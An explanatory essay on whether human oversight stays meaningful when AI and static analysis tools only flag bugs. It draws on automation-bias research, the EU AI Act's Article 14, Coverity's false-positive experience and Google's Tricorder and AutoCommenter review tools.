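# When AI only finds the bugs and people write the fixes: does human oversight of software stay meaningful?

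## What a detection-only role is and how to judge who is in control

Programmers change large programs in small steps. Someone writes a proposed change, which most projects call a patch or a pull request, and other people review it. A maintainer, who decides what enters the code base, then accepts or rejects it. Reviewers have used tools to help them for decades. Older tools do static analysis, which means they check source code for defects without running it, often by matching it against known patterns of error. Newer ones use AI language models, which can comment on a change in ordinary prose. Each suspected problem that a tool reports is called a finding, whether or not the problem is real.

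In a detection-only role, AI may report bugs, but people write every change that fixes them. This suits a project that wants AI's help but worries about AI's code. Whoever writes a fix has to work out what the code does, and can answer questions about it afterwards. A wrong finding wastes somebody's time, which is less serious than a wrong fix that gets through review and becomes part of the program. It is harder to say whether the arrangement also leaves people in control, because writing the fix is only one of several decisions between a suspected bug and repaired code.

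### Five decisions between a suspected bug and a repair

Suppose a tool reports that a function in a billing program may crash when a customer's record is missing. Five things need deciding:

1. Where to look. The program may have thousands of functions, and the finding puts this one in front of a person.
2. Whether the finding is real. Code elsewhere may guarantee that the record always exists.
3. Whether it matters. A crash in a monthly summary that someone can rerun is a nuisance. A crash halfway through charging a card is worse.
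4. How to fix it. A programmer could skip missing records, or could find out why they go missing.
5. Whether to merge the fix into the code base.

Programmers call the middle of this list triage: deciding which findings are real, which matter and which to deal with first.

The detection-only rule reserves only the writing of the fix for people. Maintainers usually decide whether to merge it as well, but they already did so before AI arrived, and the rule adds nothing to that authority. The tool can still influence the other decisions. If it ranks findings by severity, it suggests which ones matter. If it explains a crash fluently, the reader begins with an argument that the finding is real. The tool can also shape the fix. When a finding ends with advice to add a check for missing records, a person is left to type two lines whose content the tool has supplied. The check stops the crash, but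 the customer never gets a bill and nobody has asked where the record went.

A detection-only tool can't change code, but it can strongly influence which code people examine. Reviewers have limited time and tend to spend it where the comments are, and experiments with code reviewers have found that AI flags draw their attention in this way. What the tool leaves out may steer people more than what it reports, because a programmer can dispute a finding but has nothing to dispute when a function isn't flagged.

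### What the error rates mean for the people downstream

A false positive is a finding that reports a problem where there is none. Precision is the share of findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports. Raising one tends to lower the other.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a serious bug. A tool catches 80% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 clean ones. Reviewers get 16 true findings and 49 false ones, so precision is 16/65, or about 25%. The tool misses the other four bad changes. Suppose someone then makes the tool stricter about what it reports, so that it catches 60% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

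| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 16 | 12 |
| False findings | 49 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 25% | about 55% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Bad changes with no finding | 4 | 8 |

A 5% error rate sounds small, but it applies to a pile of clean changes 49 times the size of the pile of bad ones. In general, if a fraction b of changes is bad, the tool catches a fraction r of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

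precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Precision therefore depends on the code as well as the tool. If more of a project's changes are bad, say 10%, the looser setting's precision rises to 64% even though the tool hasn't improved.

If a finding takes 15 minutes to check, reviewers spend about 16 hours on the looser setting's findings and about five and a half on the stricter one's. The looser setting catches four more bugs, each requiring roughly two hours and 40 minutes of extra review. That is a reasonable amount of time for a bug that would let an attacker in, but a lot for one that would misalign a button. The person who configures the tool often chooses between the settings before any reviewer opens a finding.

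Measuring precision also requires knowing which findings are correct. In a working project, it is easier to observe what developers do. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an article by Google engineers, defines an effective false positive as a finding after which the developer took no positive action. A report of a real fault is therefore an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand the message and moves on. An incorrect finding is not an effective false positive if it leads the developer to improve the code. Google gives a Java example in its guidance on static analysis. Programmers sometimes call a method named "contains" on a table of keys and values, thinking that it searches the keys when it searches the values, so the tool flags the call. A developer who did mean to search the values may still respond by switching to an equivalent method with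 a clearer name. Google collects some of its data on effective false positives from buttons that reviewers click beside each warning.

Fix rate, the share of findings that lead to a change in the code, is the simplest measure and the easiest to misread. Of the 65 findings from the looser setting, developers might repair 10 of the 16 real bugs and also change the code in response to 16 of the 49 false findings, sometimes because the result reads better and sometimes because complying is quicker than arguing. The fix rate would then be 26/65, or 40%, well above the tool's precision of about 25%. A manager could take that as a sign that the tool is useful, but the rate could be the same if the team had stopped thinking about the findings before acting on them.

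### Alarms, silence and automation bias

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators distinguish compliance with a warning system, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which means relaxing when it stays silent. A code reviewer complies by acting on the tool's findings and relies on it by reviewing unflagged changes less carefully. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and missed problems to reduce reliance.

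Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested that expectation on 32 students. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge had left its safe range. The gauge failed on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help. A second had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

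Students with the perfect alarm responded to a real failure in 0.41 seconds, and those with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds because they stopped to check, and they still went along with about a third of the false alarms. Their alarm was right 40 times out of 72, a precision of about 56%, which is close to the stricter setting in the example above. In this experiment, such an aid was worse than none. However, failures came on half the trials, and checking a gauge is much simpler than reviewing someone else's code, so the result is a warning about low precision but should not be used to set a threshold for it.

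False alarms damaged reliance too. Students in the false-alarm group tracked the target worse even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking over at the gauge. They also told real failures from normal readings less accurately than the students with no alarm, so distrust made them check more without making them more accurate. A designer would consider that extra checking wasted attention, and the result is also discouraging for anyone who wants people to keep checking unflagged code.

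When alarms are often false, most people respond to only some of them. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. A reviewer who did the same with a tool of 25% precision would investigate about one finding in four. If the reviewer chose no better than chance, they would investigate about four of the 16 real bugs.

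The cry-wolf effect does not appear everywhere. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 automatic warnings that aircraft were getting too close to each other. About 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true ones or ignore more of them. They had often begun to act before the alert came. This is probably because controllers watch the traffic anyway, so they can judge an alert against what they already know. A maintainer who knows a piece of code well may be able to do the same, but a volunteer who opens an unfamiliar file because a tool flagged it probably can't.

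Trusting a tool too much causes a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow the tool's output, or miss what it omits, instead of judging for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the founding experiments. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

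The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, so removing it would not have helped overall. An average score hides the fact that the aid made students worse in the places where it failed.

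Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed just as many unannounced events. This is a concern for any project that relies on a second reviewer, or a reminder to be careful, to catch what its tool misses.

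Computer-aided detection in mammography is a closer parallel because the tool has a detection-only role. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to call the patient back. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 cases that included an unusual number of cancers the tool had missed. When the tool had put no marks on a cancer, readers made the right decision 21% of the time. A different group of 19 readers, who saw the same films without the tool, were right 46% of the time on those cancers. When the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably undetectable, the figures were 33% with the tool and 54% without it. They could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the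 gap. An earlier and larger trial of the same tool had found no significant effect on readers' average performance.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways silence could do this. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd, seen that the tool had not marked it, and dismissed it. If the second happens, a tool meant only to direct attention also influences the decision about whether a problem is real. Alberdi et al. (2009) later argued that "over-reliance" is a misleading word for such errors, because several mechanisms produce them and training or new procedures address only some of those mechanisms.

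Relying on a tool's silence is often reasonable, which makes the habit hard to correct. In the worked example's looser setting, an unflagged change has about a one in 234 chance of containing a serious bug, against one in 50 for a change picked at random. A busy reviewer who reads unflagged changes lightly is using time sensibly, but all four missed bugs are among them. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, students who knew that their alarm missed most failures accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases it missed. A better tool removes that reason to keep looking, so the bugs it still misses may be the ones least likely to get careful human attention.

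### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what human oversight requires for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must reach its user in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and cannot do, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

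The Article 14 duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that deployers, the organisations that use these systems, have a separate duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An ordinary bug-finder on a software project appears to fall into neither group, so Article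 14 can serve as a standard for judging such projects but does not bind them.

This standard doesn't fully cover missed bugs, because an overseer can only override output and a missed bug produces none. The overseer is left with an understanding of the tool's limits and an awareness of automation bias. Skitka's training result suggests that this awareness helps more when the tool makes a wrong recommendation than when it misses a bug. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers have the duty to enable awareness, while the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and organisation help cause it. They add that automation bias would be hard to prove in any given case, since often nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

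Meaningful oversight needs people who have the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different decision from the tool's, and who sometimes do. The opposite is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without independently judging it. Telling which is happening requires checking four things about how a project works in practice, because its written rules cannot settle the question.

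Control depends partly on how easily the person can reject a finding. Formal authority means little if accepting a finding takes a minute and rejecting it takes an hour of written argument. The number of findings matters too. At 15 minutes each, the 49 false findings in the example would take more than 12 hours, which a volunteer maintainer may not have.

One test of who is in control is whether reviewers reject findings for good reasons. If a tool has 25% precision, meaning that a quarter of its findings are real bugs, a reviewer who rejects three quarters of them looks perfectly calibrated but might be rejecting the real bugs. A good reason concerns the code ("the caller already checks for this"), not just the tool's reputation. Someone who knows the code can check this by reviewing a sample of the rejected findings.

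The hardest sign of control to observe is whether the person still looks for bugs where the tool flagged nothing, because a missed bug leaves no trace until it causes trouble. A project could count the defects that reviewers find unaided before and after it adopts a tool. It could also study cases that the tool is known to have missed, as Alberdi and colleagues did. Fix rates and precision don't help here because they cover only what the tool flagged.

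The detection-only rule helps most with whether the person understands the fix, because writing a repair usually forces some understanding. It doesn't guarantee it, though. The programmer who added a check for missing customer records wrote the whole change and would still struggle to explain why the records were missing. A maintainer can test for understanding in an ordinary review by asking what caused the fault and what other repair the programmer considered.

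## Coverity and the point at which developers stop trusting warnings

Coverity is a commercial static analyser that began as a research project at Stanford University. Its creators started selling it in 2002, and by December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. It isn't an AI tool in the current sense, because it checks code against rules that its makers wrote, but its customers used it only to find bugs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block et al., 2010), the makers' account of the business, describes how the customers' programmers behaved.

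A typical rule is that a program must release every lock it acquires. A lock stops two parts of the program from changing the same data at once. Coverity traces the possible paths through the source code and reports any path that acquires a lock without releasing it. Most customers ran it overnight. The findings went into a database, where programmers labelled each one a true error or a false positive.

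### Thirty per cent and twenty per cent

In the experience of Coverity's makers, a false-positive rate above 30% "easily" causes problems, because people ignore the tool and true bugs get lost among the false ones. Each checker in the tool looks for one kind of error, and the company aimed for less than 20% false positives in its "stable" checkers. When it had to choose, it usually preferred reporting fewer false positives to finding more bugs.

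Both numbers are judgements by Bessey and colleagues, who give no measurements of how customers behaved at different rates and warn against drawing lessons from a single company. They learned much of what they report in sales trials, where an engineer ran Coverity on a prospective customer's code and presented the results within hours. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence of when a buyer loses patience than of which setting would leave the fewest bugs in the code.

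These rates are the share of findings that are false, so a 30% false-positive rate means 70% precision. Even the stricter setting in the earlier worked example falls well short of that. To stay under 30% while still catching 12 bad changes, that tool could wrongly flag at most five of the 980 clean ones. To stay under 20%, it could wrongly flag at most two.

The order of the findings also mattered, because people tended to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three were false. An obviously silly false positive could be especially harmful because it embarrassed whoever had argued for buying the tool.

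### How distrust feeds on itself

Suppose Coverity reports 100 problems in a program and 80 of them are real. Twenty of the real ones are hard to follow because the fault appears only after a particular chain of function calls. A programmer who trusts the tool might spend an hour on one of these, but after dismissing several false positives, they are more likely to assume the tool is wrong and label the finding false.

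If programmers do this to all 20, the database will show a false-positive rate of 40% when the real rate is 20%. The inflated rate looks like proof that the tool is unreliable, so the team spends less time on the next hard findings, mislabels more of them, and trusts the tool even less.

Bessey and colleagues saw this cycle start even when the findings were true. People labelled a real error false because they didn't understand it, and after doing this once, they found it easier to do again. Coverity's makers had expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but they gave up that hope because no improvement in the analysis can stop a reader from misjudging a correct finding.

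Coverity also carries the labels over to later runs so that nobody has to reject the same finding twice. This saves time when the finding is false, but if the bug is real, one person's mistake can hide it from colleagues who might have understood it.

Dawson Engler, who co-wrote the article, had already tested part of this account on real data. In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler (2009) followed 2,125 Coverity findings in the Linux kernel between February 2006 and December 2007. Developers triaged 61% of the findings, though no policy required them to look at any. They triaged 56% of the findings in a file's next scan if they had marked at least one earlier finding in that file as a false positive, and 67% if they had marked at least one as a true bug.

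Developers' attention fell most for the two checkers with the highest false-positive rates. They triaged 72% of each checker's findings from the first scan, but only 37% and 41% from later scans. Across all checkers, the triage rate fell only slightly, from 63% to 59%.

This fits the makers' story without proving all of it. Where developers had triaged nothing in a file's previous scan, they triaged only 50% in the next one, so a general lack of interest in the file reduced triage more than a false positive did. One of the two noisy checkers also required developers to read several functions to judge a single finding, so they may have been avoiding hard work as well as an unreliable checker. Developers also decided which findings counted as false positives, so the data can't show how many of these were real bugs that somebody had misunderstood. The evidence for that step in the loop is mostly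 the makers' anecdotes.

### What customers did with true findings

Coverity reported that the body of a loop could never run, and the programmer replied that this was a false positive because a loop always executes at least once. Other programmers insisted that the C language standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. The standard doesn't allow this, and this kind of error can corrupt memory.

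These programmers had judged the findings and given reasons that concerned the code, but the reasons were wrong. A project that asks people to justify each rejection therefore also needs someone who can check the justification. Coverity lost sales when it argued with customers, so it tried to get as many people as possible into the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the bug.

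Some customers agreed that a bug was real but didn't care. When Coverity's makers asked what would happen if a program hit a serious memory error, these customers said it would crash and "We'll get a call." Ignoring a bug can be a reasonable decision about priorities, but Bessey and colleagues suspected that it often reflected a lack of accountability, since developers who don't suffer from a bug often don't care about it.

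Customers with more than about 1,000 findings usually recorded them all as a baseline and fixed only new ones. A good argument for this is that editing code nobody has touched for years can break it. But it also means that whether anyone considers a bug depends on its age rather than the damage it could do.

Managers had a different reason to dislike findings, which was that a better tool could make their error graphs look worse. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity reported about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600 because it detected more bugs, even though the code had improved. The manager was furious that the upgrade had "undone" the team's work, and wanted to know why the tool had missed those bugs the first time.

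Some customers responded by never upgrading. Others, especially companies that used Coverity to decide whether a release was ready, refused to upgrade before a release, when new findings would have been most useful. Coverity's makers therefore tried to keep the change in findings between versions below 5%, which ruled out many techniques that might have found more bugs.

Coverity's makers also withheld checks that users couldn't follow. For many years the tool did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The makers could find these errors without too much difficulty but could not explain them to many of their users. Customers therefore had a great deal of influence over the tool, but not the kind that oversight requires, because programmers who would have understood a concurrency finding never got one to accept or reject.

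### What developers say they will tolerate

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and got 375 replies. Among other things, they asked for the highest false-positive rate each developer would accept. The table shows the answers alongside the time needed to find one real bug, assuming as before that each finding takes 15 minutes to check.

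| Share of findings that are false | Developers who would accept it | Checking time per real bug |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | about 16 minutes |
| 15% | 47% | about 18 minutes |
| 20% | 24% | about 19 minutes |
| 30% | 24% at most | about 21 minutes |

Christakis and Bird advise toolmakers to aim for a rate no higher than 15–20%, and regard this as consistent with Coverity's target. Their own numbers suggest that it is generous, since three quarters of the respondents would not accept 20%. (Google later set a limit of 10% on unhelpful warnings.)

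Developers' acceptance of warnings collapses while the time needed to check them barely rises. The wasted time seems too small to explain the drop, even though false findings may take longer to check than real ones because the reader has to rule out every way the fault could occur. The drop is easier to explain if developers treat each false finding as evidence about whether the next one deserves their attention. Coverity's makers describe it this way.

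Survey answers may also differ from what people do. 49.3% of respondents preferred fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real problems, and 50.7% preferred catching more real problems even with more false positives. Yet when they ranked what annoyed them about these tools, too many false positives came third, behind irrelevant checks being on by default and badly worded warnings. Missing too many problems came near the bottom, though developers see every false positive and rarely learn what the tool missed.

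For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. They did not ask at what point developers stop trusting warnings. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including its volume and false positives, and 19 said tools often failed to explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Some said they could tolerate many false positives if the tool presented its findings better. The sample is small, and 16 of the 20 worked at one large company, but the interviews support the view of Coverity's makers that a finding people can't understand does much the same damage as a false one.

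One interviewee wanted to record a judgement such as "this isn't a problem now, but may be in the future", with the conditions stated. A "false positive" button can't record that, so someone who later changes the code would see that a colleague had rejected the finding but couldn't tell that the reason no longer applied.

False positives remain the standard complaint. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on tools that look for security flaws, and more than two thirds of the papers mentioned false positives. Black Duck, which now sells Coverity, still advertises the tool's low false-positive rate.

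### Teams that put up with the noise

Some developers keep reading warnings even when more than 30% are false. *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017), a short blog post by a programmer who had worked on such tools as a student, describes people in various projects "ploughing through reams of false positives" in case some were real. O'Callahan quotes a user whose very expensive tool missed obvious bugs and flagged good code, apparently at random, but who still thought it worthwhile because it found bugs that people had missed. A commenter guessed that the tool was Fortify, a security analyser. Christakis and Bird report that Microsoft had tried Fortify on two very large code bases and found its rules thorough but "very noisy".

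The arithmetic can favour these teams. If 90% of findings are false and each takes 15 minutes to check, finding a real bug takes two and a half hours, which is not long for a serious security flaw. *Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022) similarly argues that a tool can save time overall even with a very high false-positive rate, because a finding takes the engineer straight to the fault and avoids the usual work of reproducing and locating it. On this view, developers resist false positives far more than the lost time justifies.

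O'Callahan's post is thin evidence because it is anecdotal and gives no rates, but it suggests that 30% is not a fixed limit of human patience. A security team that expects most findings to be false and has the job of checking them is in a different position from a programmer who gets the same list on top of other work. Microsoft's developers were divided on when they would be most willing to deal with false positives, with 55% choosing cases where the mistake is easy to spot over cases where the code is critical.

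### Fixes that people wrote without investigating

Coverity's users could reject any finding, and rejecting one usually took less effort than understanding it. They often rejected findings because of the tool's reputation, or because a finding looked difficult, without judging whether it was right.

The same thing could happen when they accepted a finding. The median patch for a Coverity finding in Guo and Engler's data was three lines long, compared with 11 for all kernel patches. Many real bugs need only a small repair, so this doesn't show that the fixes were bad. Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams later found similarly short fixes in five large open-source projects (*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, 2019). Developers in those projects changed the code in response to between 27% and 50% of findings. In four of the projects, Coverity's severity rating had no detectable relation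 to how quickly developers fixed a finding. They evidently weren't following the tool's ranking, although the data can't show whether they had a better one.

Some kernel developers did worry about the short fixes. Guo and Engler quote a 2005 email in which Jean Delvare told a prolific contributor he suspected him of trying to fix as many bugs as possible in a short time without investigating each one. Delvare objected that a warning marks suspect code, and a quick fix removes the warning, so nobody has a reason to go back and look at the code.

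## Google's Tricorder and the 10% limit on unhelpful warnings

Google's engineers also tried Coverity and largely stopped using it. They tried hardest to adopt FindBugs, a free tool that searches Java programs for code patterns that are often mistakes. Between 2006 and 2011, Google tried three times to get its engineers to act on FindBugs findings and failed each time. The replacement, Tricorder, lets developers influence which findings they see.

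### Three attempts with FindBugs

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs every night over its whole Java code base and listing the findings on a web dashboard, but few engineers visited it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes this to the dashboard being outside their usual work and to the difficulty of telling new problems from old ones.

A small team then started reading the findings itself and filing bug reports for the most important ones. *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) gives the early results. The two engineers who read the 1,127 findings judged that 193 described problems that could not happen and 127 described problems that would hardly matter. Developers fixed 518 of the remaining 807 and left 289 open.

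In May 2009 Google tried a larger version, with hundreds of engineers working through FindBugs findings over one week. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but developers fixed only 640. Even if all 640 fixes came from those reports, nearly two thirds of the reports led to no fix.

A bug report does not give developers the time or a reason to fix the bug. Much of this code was already running without visible trouble, and testing and review had probably caught its worst errors, so the remaining bugs were often real but unimportant. Ayewah and colleagues found the same in Sun's standard Java software. They attributed only five of 379 findings to faulty analysis, but judged that another 160 could not occur or would have little effect. FindBugs has no information about a program's purpose, so it can detect odd code more easily than harmful code.

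The age of the code also mattered. At Google, the bugs that developers fixed were five months old on average, while those they left open were nine months old. The original programmer had often moved to another project, and people trusted code that had worked for a long time. Changing old code is also risky. In Google's example, a developer who responds to a warning about code that never runs by adding a call to it may cause untested code to run.

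Leaving a bug open could therefore be a sound decision, and the engineers who made it were in control. But exercising that control took hundreds of people a week, and most of the findings they judged led to no change.

In its third attempt, Google put FindBugs comments into code review. Engineers could hide findings or filter them by confidence, so colleagues on the same project saw different lists. One might clean up a problem while another added new examples of it. Developers also lost trust in the results because of effective false positives, which are findings they took no action on. Google dropped the system in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. In 2014, only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs, and 20 of them ran it just once.

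### How Tricorder works

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe the platform that Google built next. Tricorder runs many separate analysers, most of them written by engineers outside the Tricorder team, and it delivers their findings during code review:

1. An author uploads a proposed change, and Tricorder sends it to the relevant analysers. Most results arrive within minutes.
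2. Each finding appears as a comment beside the line it concerns, where both the author and the human reviewer can see it. By default, most analysers comment only on lines that the author has changed.
3. Either person can press "Not useful" and send a complaint to whoever maintains the analyser.
4. The reviewer can press "Please fix", which asks the author to deal with the finding. Reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has done so, and the request is then hard to refuse.
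5. If the finding comes with a suggested fix, the author can preview it and apply it with a click.

If N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix", then

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A).

An analyser's "Not useful" rate is 12% if developers click "Not useful" 12 times, click "Please fix" 60 times and apply 28 fixes. Under the 2015 rules, an analyser that reached 10% went on probation, and its maintainer had to show progress. The Tricorder team could switch it off at once if its rate exceeded 25%. By 2018, the team was disabling any analyser above 10% until its maintainer improved it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that its lead author first chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", though the limit appears to suit developers.

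Before launch, the team measures a new analyser's precision directly by running it on existing code and checking a sample of the findings by hand. The findings must also be easy to understand and potentially important. After launch, the team judges the analyser mainly by clicks.

Tricorder's findings have no severity ratings. The team removed them because it wanted to show only findings that matter, and to improve or drop the rest. Readers are therefore not influenced by a tool's ranking, but the people who choose the analysers make much of the decision about what matters.

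### What the clicks measure

The two papers give these daily averages:

| | 2015 paper | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| "Please fix" clicks | 716 | more than 5,000 |
| "Not useful" clicks | 48 | 250 |

Developers also applied about 3,000 automated fixes a day in 2018, so the not-useful rate was about 3%. It had typically been around 5% in the earlier period.

In 2015 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, and these low rates are based on the 0.8% on which people pressed "Please fix" or "Not useful". Most of the rest were about unchanged lines of code and stayed hidden, but Google could not measure how many findings people had looked at. About 85% of all findings came from style checkers, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how developers treat reports of serious bugs.

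The not-useful rate can also differ greatly from the share of effective false positives. Suppose an analyser produces 1,000 findings. Reviewers press "Please fix" on 95, someone presses "Not useful" on five, and nobody clicks on the other 900. The not-useful rate is 5%, or five of the 100 clicks. If developers ignored all 900, 90.5% of the findings were effective false positives. If they fixed all 900 without clicking, 0.5% were.

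Sadowski and colleagues know that the click data is incomplete. Programmers often fix a problem before the reviewer sees it, or make the repair in their own editor, and people who don't plan to act on a finding may not bother to complain about it. The researchers still consider the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance". Measuring annoyance is useful for keeping developers' attention, but it is a poor guide to whether a finding is true. A reviewer who pressed "Please fix" on every finding without reading it would lower the analyser's not-useful rate and make the analyser look better.

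### Who controls the tool

When a programmer at Google complains about a warning, the complaint reaches a colleague who can change the analyser. In 2014 one team added a check for a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder "%s". About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. The warning was right every time, because these programmers had used other placeholders. The team rewrote the message to state the rule, and the complaints stopped.

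Coverity's customers might have labelled those findings false and hidden them from their colleagues. At Google, the same misunderstanding led to a clearer explanation, but only because somebody read the complaints and checked them against the code. A maintainer who looked only at the click rate could have removed a correct check.

Removing individual settings also helped expose faults in the checkers. Early versions of the review tool let each person hide the style checkers they disliked, so nobody had a reason to report bad findings. When Google removed those settings, users complained, and the Tricorder team discovered that its C++ checker was also running on Objective-C files. The team fixed that checker and switched off another, for web pages, that was nearly always unhelpful.

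The 10% limit can remove a noisy analyser that finds serious bugs, because the formula counts a click about a security flaw the same as a click about spacing. Suppose 80 of an analyser's 100 findings are real security flaws, and developers press "Please fix" on those 80 and "Not useful" on the other 20. Its rate is 20%, so under the 2018 rule it is turned off until it improves, and its warnings about real flaws disappear from review along with the false ones.

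Google reduces this problem in two ways. In 2018 it had about 70 optional analysers, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. It also shows some noisier results in its code-search tool, where a dedicated team can work through them. But someone has to know that an optional analyser exists and think it worth enabling, and developers who never enable it don't see the problems it would have found.

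Users can't judge recall, the share of real problems Tricorder finds, in the same way, because a missed problem produces no warning with a button to click. Nearly all of Tricorder's analysers examine one function at a time, so they can miss faults that arise from how several functions work together. Google had not made deeper analysis across functions a priority by 2018, partly because of the work needed to reduce its false positives.

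Developers can correct some of these omissions by writing analysers. Of the 146 analysers that Tricorder had in January 2018, 125 came from outside its team, and contributors often wrote a check after tracking down a bug of that kind. This gives developers real influence over what the tool checks for. This approach works best for bugs that someone has already found without the tool and can describe as a simple pattern.

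Individual programmers can't always reject a finding. Some teams set particular checks to block a change, and Google builds its most reliable checks into the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so code that fails them won't build. Google requires these compiler checks to have no effective false positives, so losing the choice to ignore them should rarely matter. But a programmer who disagrees with a check has to persuade the people who maintain it, which makes control collective.

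### Fixes applied with one click

Many Tricorder findings come with code that repairs the problem, so the system already does more than find bugs. Google wants tools to fix problems automatically whenever they can. Its engineers still decide during review whether to apply a suggested fix, and another person must approve the whole change, but the author of the change might not write any of the repair.

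Some bugs are so simple that typing the fix by hand would hardly improve anyone's understanding. If a programmer has passed two values to a function in the wrong order, for example, the repair is to swap them. A suggested fix can also help people who write their own. When Sadowski and colleagues looked at clicks on one bug-finder, previews of suggested fixes rose and fell with "Please fix" requests, while far fewer authors pressed "Apply fix". They suspect that authors opened the preview to see what was wrong and then made the change in their own editor. A detection-only rule would count this as a human repair even if the author had copied the suggestion line by line.

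When Google adds a check to the compiler, the team generates fixes for every existing instance of the problem, because the affected code would otherwise stop building. It tests the fixes and sends each one to the owners of the code. In a survey of developers who received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. Owners eventually approved all the changes, which could be because the fixes were simple and correct or because the owners had stopped reading them.

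### AutoCommenter and newer AI reviewers

Tricorder's original analysers mostly followed rules that people wrote. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, which uses a language model instead. Google trained the model on about 800,000 examples from code reviews in which a person had linked to one of the company's coding guidelines. The model reads a file, picks out a line and names the guideline that the line seems to break. It checks for good practice more than for bugs, but its comments have the same buttons as Tricorder's.

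At first AutoCommenter showed a comment only if the model's confidence score was above 0.98, which protected users' trust. Its developers then checked the findings it withheld, which users of a tool can rarely do. They sampled several hundred results and found that around 80% of the predictions below the threshold were correct. They replaced it with a separate threshold for each guideline.

About 3,000 volunteers tried the system from July 2022. After several months, only 54% of the comments that received feedback were received positively. Fifteen of the developers' colleagues then rated about 370 of these comments without seeing the original reactions, and found 60% useful. Some of the unpopular comments were correct but trivial, such as one about a missing full stop. Others cited a guideline so long that the code's author couldn't tell which part applied. The developers suppressed comments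 about 22 guidelines and rewrote the summaries of others, which raised the useful share to 80%, the target for a wider launch.

An 80% useful share means 20% of the feedback was negative. That is twice Tricorder's limit, although the two formulas count slightly different clicks. Feedback was again sparse, with about 10% of comments in code review receiving any. Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of the code and estimated that developers resolved about 40% of the comments, which means many developers acted on comments without clicking to give feedback.

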